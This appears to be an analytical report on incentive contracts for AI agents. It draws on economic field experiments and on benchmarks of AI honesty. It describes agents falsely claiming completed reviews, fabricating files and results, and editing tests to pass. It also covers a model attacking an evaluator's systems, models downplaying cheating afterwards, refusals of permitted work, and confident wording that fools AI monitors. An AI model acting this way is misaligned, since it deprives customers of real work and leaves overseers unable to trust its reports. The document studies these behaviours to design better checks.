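But an AI that feigns failure also collects a wage. Adding failure pay to payment by results has the same weakness, and risk aversion limits how far a larger reward for success can correct it. To the AI in this example, a 72% chance of any sum, however large, is worth at most a guaranteed payment of about $127 (−100 × ln(0.28)). If it could collect $130 by reporting failure, no reward for success would make it prefer to work.

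For small sums, this degree of risk aversion hardly matters. If the amounts in the running example are in dollars, the bonus needed to make the agent work rises only from $20 to about $20.04. Paying by results is therefore reasonable for small tasks whose results people can verify. For larger stakes, Forethought's basic deal is a wage that continues as long as the AI follows instructions and nobody catches it doing anything suspicious. An AI that fakes failure then risks losing its future wages, but only if people have some chance of finding out.

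### Whether people will keep their promises

An AI has good reasons to doubt that people will pay. Developers control almost everything it sees, and both developers and users may make it fake offers. Society may also change so much before a delayed payment is due that nobody honours it.

Forethought's first recommendation is to start paying AIs now and build a record of doing so. It also lists stronger commitments: personal promises, company honesty policies, a charitable trust legally required to meet reasonable requests from AIs, and finally a legal right for AIs to own property and make contracts. Small payments help because a competent AI can see that people lose little by keeping their word.

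A payer's record of paying wages on time is weaker evidence that it will pay for past failures, because whoever decides in five years whether a failure was honest could save money by calling it feigned. This problem of subjective evaluation is a reason to place the money with an independent trust that gains nothing by refusing to pay.

Pan prefers to avoid long-term promises where possible and favours quick payments that the AI can verify and people cannot take back. Such payments suit a deal for evidence that people can check immediately, but not a report of an unverifiable failure, because the developer could not withhold the money if it later learned that the AI had lied. A developer could pay part at once and leave the rest with the trust. The AI would then have to rely on people for only part of its pay, but it would keep the first part even if it had lied.

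### Can developers train the right preferences?

An AI might also conclude that it should abandon a preference for $394 over a slightly smaller chance of the universe. Forethought answers that constant absolute risk aversion satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades it accepts one by one. An AI that dislikes a gamble also won't find a series of such gambles attractive. These arguments give an AI that already has the preference little reason to abandon it, but they do not show that training will produce the preference.

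In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to produce risk aversion in four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, including Forethought's utility function, and trained each model to answer as it would have with the description in its prompt. They trained the models on open-ended decisions about money, computing power and other resources, then tested them on choices between gambles with stated probabilities.

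Training made the models substantially more risk-averse, but unevenly. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the questions, for instance by replacing numerical probabilities with words, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. For the Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of risk aversion.

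All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. If that preference carried over to real payments, delayed payment would cost more. At a discount rate of 30% a year instead of 10%, the promise of $633 in five years would have to rise to about $1,460. But the gambles in the tests were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do with real money or a real chance to take control.

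Leading commercial models are still far from Forethought's target. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much four of them would give up to avoid risk. At the smallest stakes, they would give up between zero and about 10% of a gamble's average value. At $10 million, the figure was about 8% for GPT 5.6 Sol, 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. These models would therefore sell such a gamble only for millions of dollars, whereas an AI with Forethought's utility function would sell a 50% chance of any sum, however large, for about $69.

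## Field and laboratory evidence from people

The Code of Hammurabi, a collection of Babylonian laws from about 1750 BCE, often used oaths to settle reports of loss that nobody could check. In Liberty Fund's *The Code of Hammurabi (Johns translation)*, a man who had caught a runaway slave and then lost him was free from blame if he swore to the owner that the slave had escaped. A robbery victim stated on oath what he had lost, and the local authorities repaid him if nobody caught the robber. A merchant's travelling agent who lost money in trading had to repay the capital, but he owed nothing if he swore that an enemy had robbed him on the road.

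If agents have nothing to fear from swearing falsely, every agent who has lost or hidden the money will say that an enemy took it. The rule can work only if they fear the gods or the neighbours more than they want the money. Modern experiments allow a rough estimate of how much people refrain from lying when no one can catch them. Field studies show what happens when the principal relies on pay and checks instead.

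### Farms

Theory predicts that a tenant who keeps more of the crop will put more effort and resources into growing it. Ordinary farm records are a poor test of this, because better farmers may also get better terms. Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Hazard*, therefore changed the terms at random. They worked with BRAC, a development organisation that leased plots of about half an acre to young women in Uganda. The 304 tenants, in 237 villages, signed contracts in 2014 that let them keep half of their crop.

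The researchers then divided the villages into three groups by lottery. Tenants in one group stayed on the original terms, and tenants in another kept 75% of the crop. In the third group, tenants kept half and were promised a payment at harvest that did not depend on what they grew. For some the amount was certain, and for others it depended partly on chance. The researchers included the payment because a 75% share also makes a tenant richer, and she might produce more simply because she is better off or wants to return a favour.

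Tenants on the original terms grew crops worth about $95 a season, adjusted for local prices. Tenants with the 75% share grew about $56 (roughly 60%) more. Those with the extra payment grew only about $5 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This supports the theory's claim that a fixed payment does not increase effort, but the evidence is imprecise. Tenants with a guaranteed payment grew about $18 more than those on the original terms, but their output was not reliably different from that of either of the other groups. The AEA RCT Registry's *Moral Hazard* entry lists only 31 villages that received the guaranteed payment.

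Tenants with the larger share spent more than twice as much on fertiliser and owned about 30% more tools. They also grew more maize, tomatoes and peanuts, which depend more on rainfall than beans do. Burchardi and colleagues estimate that the extra inputs and the extra risk each account for about half of the increase in output, although the split depends on their assumptions. Total hours worked did not clearly change. The usual picture of an agent as lazy or diligent leaves out these effects of the share on investment and risk-taking.

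The landlord received less, about $38 (a quarter of $151) instead of about $48 (half of $95). Burchardi and colleagues estimate that tenants valued the better terms at $45 to $55 a season, so in principle they could have paid the landlord a fixed rent of $10 or more on top of the 25% and still been better off. BRAC had chosen sharecropping because focus groups suggested that most tenants would not want a fixed rent. Tenants could not easily borrow, and they worried about a bad harvest.

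A tenant who owes a share of her crop gains by understating it, so the researchers did not rely on tenants' reports for any of these payments. Instead, they sent agriculture students to the plots before the harvest. The students marked out small squares, estimated what every plant inside them would yield, and valued the crop at local market prices. BRAC based its share on these estimates. Tenants could still have harvested some of the crop before the students arrived, but Burchardi and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none that would explain their results.

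When the tenants later reported their own harvests, their figures were lower than the students' estimates in every group, and the differences between groups were much smaller. This does not prove they lied, because they were recalling a past harvest while the students had estimated a future one. But a landlord who relied on the tenants' figures would have collected less and might have concluded that a larger share hardly mattered. Few landlords could afford the land measurements, crop assessments and soil tests, which used up a large part of the research budget, when a typical plot produced only about $95 a season.

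The size of the gain is also uncertain. It was 69% in the first season and 27% in the second, when tenants learned of their better terms three months late because of an administrative problem. In the first season, the researchers could not assess the crops of about a quarter of the tenants on the original terms, though their main result held under extreme assumptions about the missing plots. The tenants had more schooling than most Ugandan farmers, and more educated tenants responded more strongly. For a farmer with average schooling, the estimated gain would be about 40% smaller.

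A landlord who charges cash rent does not need to measure the crop. Allen and Lueck studied the choice between cash rent and crop sharing in *Contract Choice in Modern Agriculture* (1992), using a large survey of farmland contracts in Nebraska and South Dakota. They argue that a farmer who pays cash is tempted to exhaust the landlord's soil. Sharing the crop weakens that temptation, but it gives the farmer a reason to under-report the harvest and requires both sides to measure and divide it. Cash rent should therefore be more common where crops are hard to measure and careless farming does little harm to the land, and the contracts broadly fitted this pattern. However, landlords and farmers chose these contracts themselves, so other differences between the farms may explain part of the pattern.

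### Minibuses

A minibus owner in Nairobi has both problems, since the driver can hide the takings and damage the vehicle. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024), in *Monitoring in Small Firms*, report an experiment with tracking devices in this industry. An earlier draft, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), describes the usual arrangement, in which the owner hires a driver by the day and sets a target, about $31 on average. The driver keeps whatever he earns above it. If he misses the target, he is supposed to hand over everything he collected, and the owner may decide not to rehire him. Adego, Demeke and colleagues (2026) describe minibus drivers in Addis Ababa who also pay owners a fixed daily fee.

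This is close to the standard debt contract, except that the owner threatens dismissal instead of an audit. Drivers are too poor to make up a shortfall or pay for repairs. A driver who expects to miss the target has little reason to keep working, because any further fares should go to the owner. He also has a reason to take bumpy shortcuts on routes where he has no licence, because they save him time and the owner pays for the damaged shock absorbers.

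A driver who hands over less than the target is in effect reporting a failure, and the owner cannot check the report because nobody has counted the passengers. Drivers handed over $26 a day on average. Dismissals were rare, with only 26 separations during the study, though they were more common after missed targets. The threat of dismissal may still have worked. Kelley and colleagues estimate from their model of the contract that the job was worth about $442 more to a driver than his next best option. If so, a 7% chance of losing the job would be enough to stop him from pocketing a whole day's target.

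Drivers did keep some of the takings on bad days. Kelley and colleagues treated this as under-reporting in their 2019 draft, *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior*, and interpreted it as a subsistence income in the 2021 draft. The two readings are compatible, because a driver who misses the target still needs money for food, and if the contract provides no failure pay, he can get that money by under-reporting his takings.

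The researchers fitted trackers to 255 minibuses and gave about half of the owners access to the data through a phone app for six months. The trackers recorded location, hours, distance and some unsafe driving, but not fares. The researchers did not tell the drivers whether the owners would see the data. By the sixth month, drivers of minibuses whose owners had access were working about an hour and a half longer each day, on top of a working day of about 14 hours. They kept closer to their licensed routes, and repair costs fell by $2 a day, or 46%.

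Revenue hardly changed, probably because longer hours made up for fewer shortcuts. The owners' profits rose by about $4.40 a day in the fourth and fifth months. At that rate the $125 device would soon pay for itself. The owners made this gain even though they knew no more about the drivers' takings than other owners did. They did know more about the distance covered and the routes taken.

The 2019 draft also reports that drivers' under-reporting of revenue fell by about $1 a day, or 16%. This figure is less reliable than those for hours and distance, which came from the trackers. No one counted the fares, so any estimate of unreported revenue depends on what drivers were willing to tell the researchers in confidence.

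Kelley and colleagues estimate that the value of the job to a driver fell by about $31, or 7%, while the owner gained about $41. Owners seem to have lowered the daily target slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Even so, 65% of drivers said in a later survey that the device made their job easier. Kelley and colleagues suggest that owners who could see more also trusted their drivers more.

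The owners used the trackers to protect their vehicles, and passenger safety did not clearly improve. The researchers then paid some drivers directly for safe driving, as measured by the trackers. Safety violations fell while the payments lasted, but the improvement disappeared when they stopped.

### Checking claims of success

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) studied a company whose call-centre employees telephoned people to ask for charitable donations. Employees earned more if they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to record pledges that nobody had made. The company called back some of the supposed donors. For the experiment, it varied how many false claims these checks revealed, without announcing the changes to employees.

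Some employees made more false claims when checks became less effective, as audit theory predicts, but a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour. The difference was related to how well employees thought the company treated them. An employer that tests weaker checks for a month and sees little change may therefore have learned only that its staff are loyal. The study covers one company and small gains for each employee, and employees who never noticed the weaker checks would also have appeared honest.

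The way an outside auditor is paid can give the auditor a reason to misreport. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission regular pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 plants over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it.

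About half of the plants moved to a new system that assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements shortly afterwards (back-checks). In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. These changes made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants in the new system also reduced their pollution.

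The experiment tested the whole package, so its results cannot be credited to the fixed fee alone. A fixed fee paid by the plant would have left the auditor dependent on the plant for the next contract, and random assignment removed that dependence. The central fee was also set to cover the full cost of taking measurements, whereas the ordinary market price was often too low for a proper audit. Without back-checks, an auditor on a fixed fee could still have invented the readings without visiting the plant.

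In theory, the fixed fee had a narrower role, because flat pay can encourage honesty only by removing the payment for a favourable report. The back-checks, and later the payments for accuracy, gave auditors a reason to visit the plant and measure carefully. Comparing the two years gives a rough idea of what the accuracy payments added, but auditors also had more experience with the system by the second year. No group of plants received the fixed fee alone, so nobody can measure its separate effect.

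### Lies that nobody can detect

In all of these studies, a lie carried some risk. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) removed that risk in *Lies in Disguise*. Participants in their laboratory rolled a die in private and reported the result, so no individual could be caught lying. They received as many Swiss francs as the number they reported, except that reporting a six paid nothing.

The theory set out earlier predicts that everyone will report a five. About 35% did, roughly twice the one in six expected from a fair die. About 6% reported a six and earned nothing. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a six, so these people were presumably honest. Since honest people roll a six only one time in six, the researchers estimated that about 39% of participants were honest. By similar reasoning, about 20% lied as much as they could. Many of the others reported a four after rolling something lower.

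Some people lie but claim less than the full amount, which is puzzling if they care only about money. One explanation is that they want to appear honest, and a claim of five looks more suspicious than a claim of four. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines 90 experiments of this general kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Larger stakes made little difference within the range studied. The paper compares many possible explanations, reports further experiments, and concludes that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

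The proof that payment cannot depend on a free report assumed that the agent loses nothing by lying. For most people, this assumption is false. A lie can feel unpleasant even if it requires no effort, and the agent will then send the best-paid report only if the extra money outweighs that unpleasantness. Economists can add a cost of lying, *L*, to the honesty condition used for audits. An agent that has failed admits it if

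*f* ≥ (1 − *p*)*b* − *pP* − *L*,

where *f* is failure pay, *b* is the bonus for success, *p* is the chance of an audit and *P* is the penalty.

In the running example, a principal that audited half of all success claims and charged no penalty needed failure pay of 20 and a bonus of 40. If lying costs the agent 5, failure pay of 10 and a bonus of 30 are enough, and average pay falls from 36 to 26. If lying costs the agent 20 or more, the principal can stop auditing and pay the original bonus of 20 whenever the agent claims success.

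A principal usually deals with a mixture of honest and dishonest people, though. Suppose it pays a bonus of 20 for every claim of success and never checks. An honest agent works, which leaves the principal with 64 on average. An agent willing to lie idles and always claims success, which leaves the principal with nothing. Paying nothing at all would leave the principal with 20, so it does better with the bonus if more than about 31% of agents are honest. If 39% are honest, it keeps about 25 on average.

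That is a small gain, and the 39% comes from die rolls worth a few francs. A market might well attract a less honest mix of people, because a job that pays on the worker's word appeals most to those willing to lie, and the die-rolling experiments did not let participants choose between jobs. The participants were also reporting luck, whereas someone who has idled for a week has to lie about his own conduct. That may feel worse, but he also has more to hide and more time to find an excuse.

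The researchers could measure lying in the group without identifying the liars because they knew how often each number should come up. A principal with enough reports can sometimes use the same method. In the running example, an agent that works on 100 separate tasks should fail about 20 times, and an idle agent about 80 times. One report of failure is weak evidence of idleness, but an agent that worked would be very unlikely to fail 60 times. However, the principal seldom knows the difficulty of its tasks as precisely as the odds of a die. To help with this, it could include some tasks that it has already solved, provided the agent cannot recognise them.

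### What could carry over to AI agents

The findings about money should carry over best to firms that sell AI services. A vendor that keeps more of the value it creates has a reason to run a better model for longer, much as the Ugandan tenants bought fertiliser. It may also take more risks. There is no reason to expect the same 60% gain, because the tenants were short of money and small extra investments may have been unusually productive. An extra flat payment did little to raise the tenants' output, and a company is even less likely to work harder out of gratitude.

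Tracking could also be useful for AI agents, because software can record what an agent does in much more detail than a device in a minibus can, provided the agent cannot alter the record. In Nairobi, tracking also needed an owner who could act on the data. The drivers had jobs worth keeping, unlike a model that runs only once, but a developer can use logs in training to give low scores to attempts in which the model barely tried.

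If an AI vendor selects and pays the firm that certifies its failure reports, that firm has the same reason to be lenient as the Gujarat auditors had when plants chose and paid them. An AI checker would not solve this if the vendor chooses its model and instructions. Random assignment, payment from a separate fund and occasional repeat checks do not depend on how a human auditor feels about lying, so they could apply to AI checkers too.

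Some of the evidence about poverty may also apply to AI systems. Like Nairobi drivers, whose liability is limited because they are poor, an AI system has limited liability because it cannot own property. If people set the system a fixed target and let it keep everything it earned above that amount, it would have the same incentive as the drivers to gamble with someone else's equipment.

People in the die experiments gave up money to be honest or to look honest, and the Babylonian oath presumably drew on similar feelings. Experiments with people cannot show whether an AI agent dislikes lying or loses anything by breaking its word. Asking a language model to swear that it tried may change its answer, because it has learned from text in which people take oaths seriously. But the model does not have to see its neighbours afterwards, as a person does. Developers may be able to train a model to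 report honestly even when a false report would earn more, which would serve the customer as well as a human conscience.

The call centre's mix of honest and dishonest employees may not carry over to AI agents either. When the company weakened its checks, the employees who stayed honest limited the damage. A customer that hires a thousand copies of one model has less of this protection. The copies can behave differently when their instructions or tasks differ, but they share the tendencies they learned in training, so if one copy habitually overclaims, many of the others probably do too.

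## Tests of what AI agents report when they fail

In the die-rolling experiments, researchers could estimate how many people lied but not which ones, because nobody else saw the rolls. Researchers who test AI agents can usually record every command an agent runs and every line it reads, and compare that record with the agent's own account of each run.

### Unfinished reviews

For the test suite OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues wrote five file-review tasks. An agent has to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, check a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review the configuration of some cloud infrastructure, or decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The tasks are long but possible, since all the files fit into every model's context window and the researchers broke no tools and withheld no files. They also asked each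 agent to report how it had scoped its review.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code. In 67.9% of the remaining 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The test was lenient, because a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file.

The agents admitted the gap in only 19.6% of the unfinished reviews, did not mention it in 27.5%, and claimed that the review was complete in 52.8%. Smyth and colleagues class the last two groups as misleading, 80.4% in total. The table gives the results for each model, out of 100 runs (40 for Gemini).

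| Model | Unfinished reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
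| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

A contract that penalised only false statements would have covered all 36 of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports but just 8 of Grok 4.6's 62. A customer that wants to know about unread files should therefore require the agent to list the files it read. Buying a stronger model would not solve the problem, because within the Claude and GPT families, stronger models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead once they had left a review unfinished.

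### A measure that ignores intent

A log of an agent's actions can refute its claim to have read every file. Software lists the files whose contents never reached the agent. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the agent's final report and decides whether the report claims the agent read them. The judge may misread a report, but nobody has to decide whether the agent meant to mislead or whether its review was good.

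A customer that holds the log could run the same check on every report at little cost. In the running example, a principal that audits every claim of success needs no failure pay. But the check shows only that the agent opened the files. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. A customer that paid by this measure would encourage agents to only glance at each file, like the labourer in Stiglitz's example who pulls only the obvious weeds.

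Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had seen at least part of every file. Differences in what the agents read explain most of this gap. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not. The false claim itself does harm because it gives the customer no reason to check the files again.

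Agents that admitted an unfinished review missed 76.8% of the defects, more than any other group, partly because a large share of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to find. Even so, a customer who paid for each defect found would have paid these honest agents less than the ones that overclaimed.

Many agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, other model instances that do the work and report back. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation for three Claude and three GPT models. Delegation made full coverage more common in both families, though the increase was not clear for GPT-5.6 Terra. But among unfinished reviews, the share that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed close to 100% for the GPT models.

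Delegation also changes which reviews remain unfinished, so this does not prove that it makes an agent less honest. The main agent may be repeating what its subagents told it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document published with the model) that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic also scores false completion claims in the Claude 5 system cards, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming among the misbehaviours OpenAI found in coding work.

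On OverclaimBench, 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report, but the benchmark does not measure how often agents overclaim in ordinary work. Its designers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2% counts only severe cases and the 55% comes from long tasks that agents often leave unfinished.

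### Broken tools and impossible tests

In September 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents about AI agents that run on Chinese models. Its report, published as The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, mentions agents that hid a failure by simulating results and fabricating files. The details match an experiment on 11 American and Chinese models by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*

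Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks that an agent could not complete as instructed. In some, the tool for reading a file was broken, and agents answered without mentioning the problem 62.5% of the time on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. In others, the agent had to download a document that did not exist, and in 45% of these cases it wrote a fake one and passed it off as real.

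The researchers counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that a file or an answer was made up. GPT-5 often wrote substitute files too, but when the document did not exist, it always labelled them as synthetic. Guo and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's work against deception explains the labelling. But when the download tool was missing, GPT-5 failed to report the problem 72.5% of the time. The study also used GPT-5 as its judge and tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

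Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models that had most often left failures unreported. The share of failures that went unreported fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems also helped, although 25–50% of failures still went unreported. A customer whose form has no space to report a problem, such as a file that would not open, should expect some invented answers however it pays the agent.

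Guo and colleagues relied on a judge model to decide which reports were deceptive. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by giving agents programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. For example, a test may require the answer 5 where the specification requires 4. The agent has instructions to follow the specification, so any program that passes all the tests must have violated it, and the pass is in effect a false report of success. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer it required.

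GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in a set drawn from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of a comparable set of short programming problems. In another set of short problems, its cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain any test that contradicted the specification.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents end a run by flagging the task for a human if they thought it was impossible. On one set of tasks from real software projects, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

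Nobody paid the agents for admitting failure. Without the new option, they had to continue for a fixed number of turns and were repeatedly told that their submissions had failed. The two OpenAI models seem to have done much of their cheating because they had no accepted way to admit failure. Customers should provide one before they consider paying for such admissions, since it costs them almost nothing.

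### Can another AI catch the false report?

A customer who cannot see the database may ask a second AI to read the agent's transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested such judges on public records of simulated customer-service work by eight families of models. The benchmark behind these records checks the final state of its database, so the researcher knows which tasks failed. In a typical false report of success, the agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

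Of the 1,730 failures, 36% ended in a false claim of success, 44% in an honest admission, and 21% in something ambiguous. False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer can check the state of the device. Advani cautions that telecom differs from the other two areas in other ways too. The lower rate is still what the theory of audits would predict, since an agent gains little from a false claim that the customer can immediately refute.

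The AI judges were poor at telling false successes from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best combination of judge and instructions scored 0.64. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A much simpler program, trained on the words that appear in false and real successes, scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If a customer used each method to send the most suspicious 10% of cases to a human reviewer, the program would catch 72% of false successes and the best judge would catch 13%.

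In the running example, a principal that catches 72% of false claims and charges no penalty can get effort and honesty for an average payment of about 24. If it catches 13%, it has to pay about 150 on average, which is more than a success is worth. The lower payment assumes that the human reviewer makes no mistakes and that agents do not learn to write differently. The second assumption could easily fail, because an agent that earns more by passing the check has a reason to find wording that changes the verdict. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, between 20% and 25% of the verdicts changed, for the simple program as well as for the AI judges.

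Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. Customers should therefore measure a monitor's accuracy on their own kind of task before basing payments on it.

Research is harder still to check, because an honest experiment often fails. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* describes a preprint in which Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan experiments, run them and write the paper. Shah found that the systems fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. They also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. He said that discovering this took a lot of sleuthing. The news report gives no rates, so it does not show how common the behaviour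 is.

A paper that reports only the best outcome can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of looking successful in any one experiment. If an agent tries it 20 times, the chance of at least one apparent success is 64%. A customer who checked the reported experiment would find that it took place and gave the reported result. Shah's team therefore asks for logs that show what a system tried, what failed and what it reported.

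### Cheating and later admission

A customer can also ask the agent afterwards whether it did anything wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute tried this in tests of hacking skill, described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Each model had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. The institute counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test.

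Every model attempted to cheat in some runs. NDTV reports that the models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, and that the OpenAI models cheated more often. An automated monitor identified the attempts and probably missed some. One task was impossible because the institute had set it up incorrectly. The model should have reported that the task could not be done, but it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

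When the institute asked the models about their conduct, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since models often described the actions they acknowledged as allowed. These results are discouraging for proposals to pay AI systems for confessions. Such a payment might buy an accurate list of a model's actions or an admission that some of them broke a rule. A model can provide the list, which the customer can compare with a log, without making the admission.

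Cheating also makes it hard to establish what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers estimates above 16 hours, including the two larger figures here, unreliable with its present tasks.

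None of these rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving the run out can overstate its ability if the model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve. This matters when a principal uses the estimate to judge whether a later report of failure is plausible. A principal that thinks the model can do 71-hour tasks will be suspicious when it fails at a 20-hour task, while one that thinks the limit is 11 hours will not.

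### Claims to have achieved less

There is far less evidence on agents that understate what they achieved. The closest measurement is in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), which used a newer set of runs on the same customer-service benchmark as Advani. The researchers required the agent to end each message to the customer with a label to show whether it was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. They then compared each label with the state of the simulated system.

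GPT-6 Astra's labels were correct 100% of the time while work was under way but only 48% of the time once the task was complete. (The researchers removed extra formatting from Astra's labels before scoring them.) Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern, and none of the three was correct more than 64% of the time after completion. Every wrong label they gave at that point named an earlier stage, so the agents sometimes reported finished work as unfinished.

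Some older models instead understated their progress in the middle of a task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct only 6% to 12% of the time at that stage, compared with 87% to 89% after completion. Across the five models that were least accurate mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong mid-task labels described the agent as not having acted yet when it had.

These reports are false, but they are probably not attempts to withhold work. Agents often labelled a finished task as being at an earlier stage when the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved, or when the correct ending was to transfer the customer to a person. An agent might reasonably think that "completed" means the customer's problem is solved. Still, a contract that gave failure pay for every task labelled unfinished would sometimes give it for finished work.

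The evidence from ImpossibleBench is weaker. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task as impossible, the agents did slightly worse on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks. One likely reason is that they flagged some tasks they could have completed, but the overall score does not show how many.

Refusals can also leave a customer without work that a model is able to do, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews in OverclaimBench. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part. An agent that openly refuses is at least honest that it did not try, so a contract can treat a refusal differently from a claim to have tried and failed.

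Research on sandbagging has shown that language models can underperform selectively when their instructions or training give them a reason to. False claims of inability are therefore possible, but this research does not establish how often models make them in ordinary work. A search that found no confirmed cases would not show that such claims are rare, because it is hard to confirm that a claim of inability is false.

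A log cannot show what a better attempt would have achieved, so researchers would have to look for an excess of reported failures across many tasks, and a small excess is hard to detect. Suppose an honest agent fails 20% of the time, and a dishonest one fails equally often but also reports 5% of its successes as failures. The dishonest agent then reports failure 24% of the time. Telling 24% from 20% by the usual statistical standards takes about 800 tasks, even if the researcher knows the honest rate exactly, so a customer with a dozen jobs could not detect the difference.

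### Lies, errors and habits of training

To lie, an agent must believe that its statement is false and mean to mislead. A log cannot prove either, but some logs come close. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, an agent searched for the dose of a drug, found nothing, and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a prohibited action and then carrying it out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own case as an exception.

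Other false reports look more like mistakes about what the task required. In scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6% to 64% across nine models, although the same work remained undone. The agents may have meant that their own part was finished. A main agent that repeats a subagent's false claim may also not intend to deceive.

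Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could make overclaiming a habit. The people or programs that grade the model's work may have given high scores to reports that merely looked complete. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported, so it never learned to distinguish doing the work from reporting it on long tasks. Their tests do not show which explanation is right. Under either one, an agent could overclaim without expecting to benefit from it.

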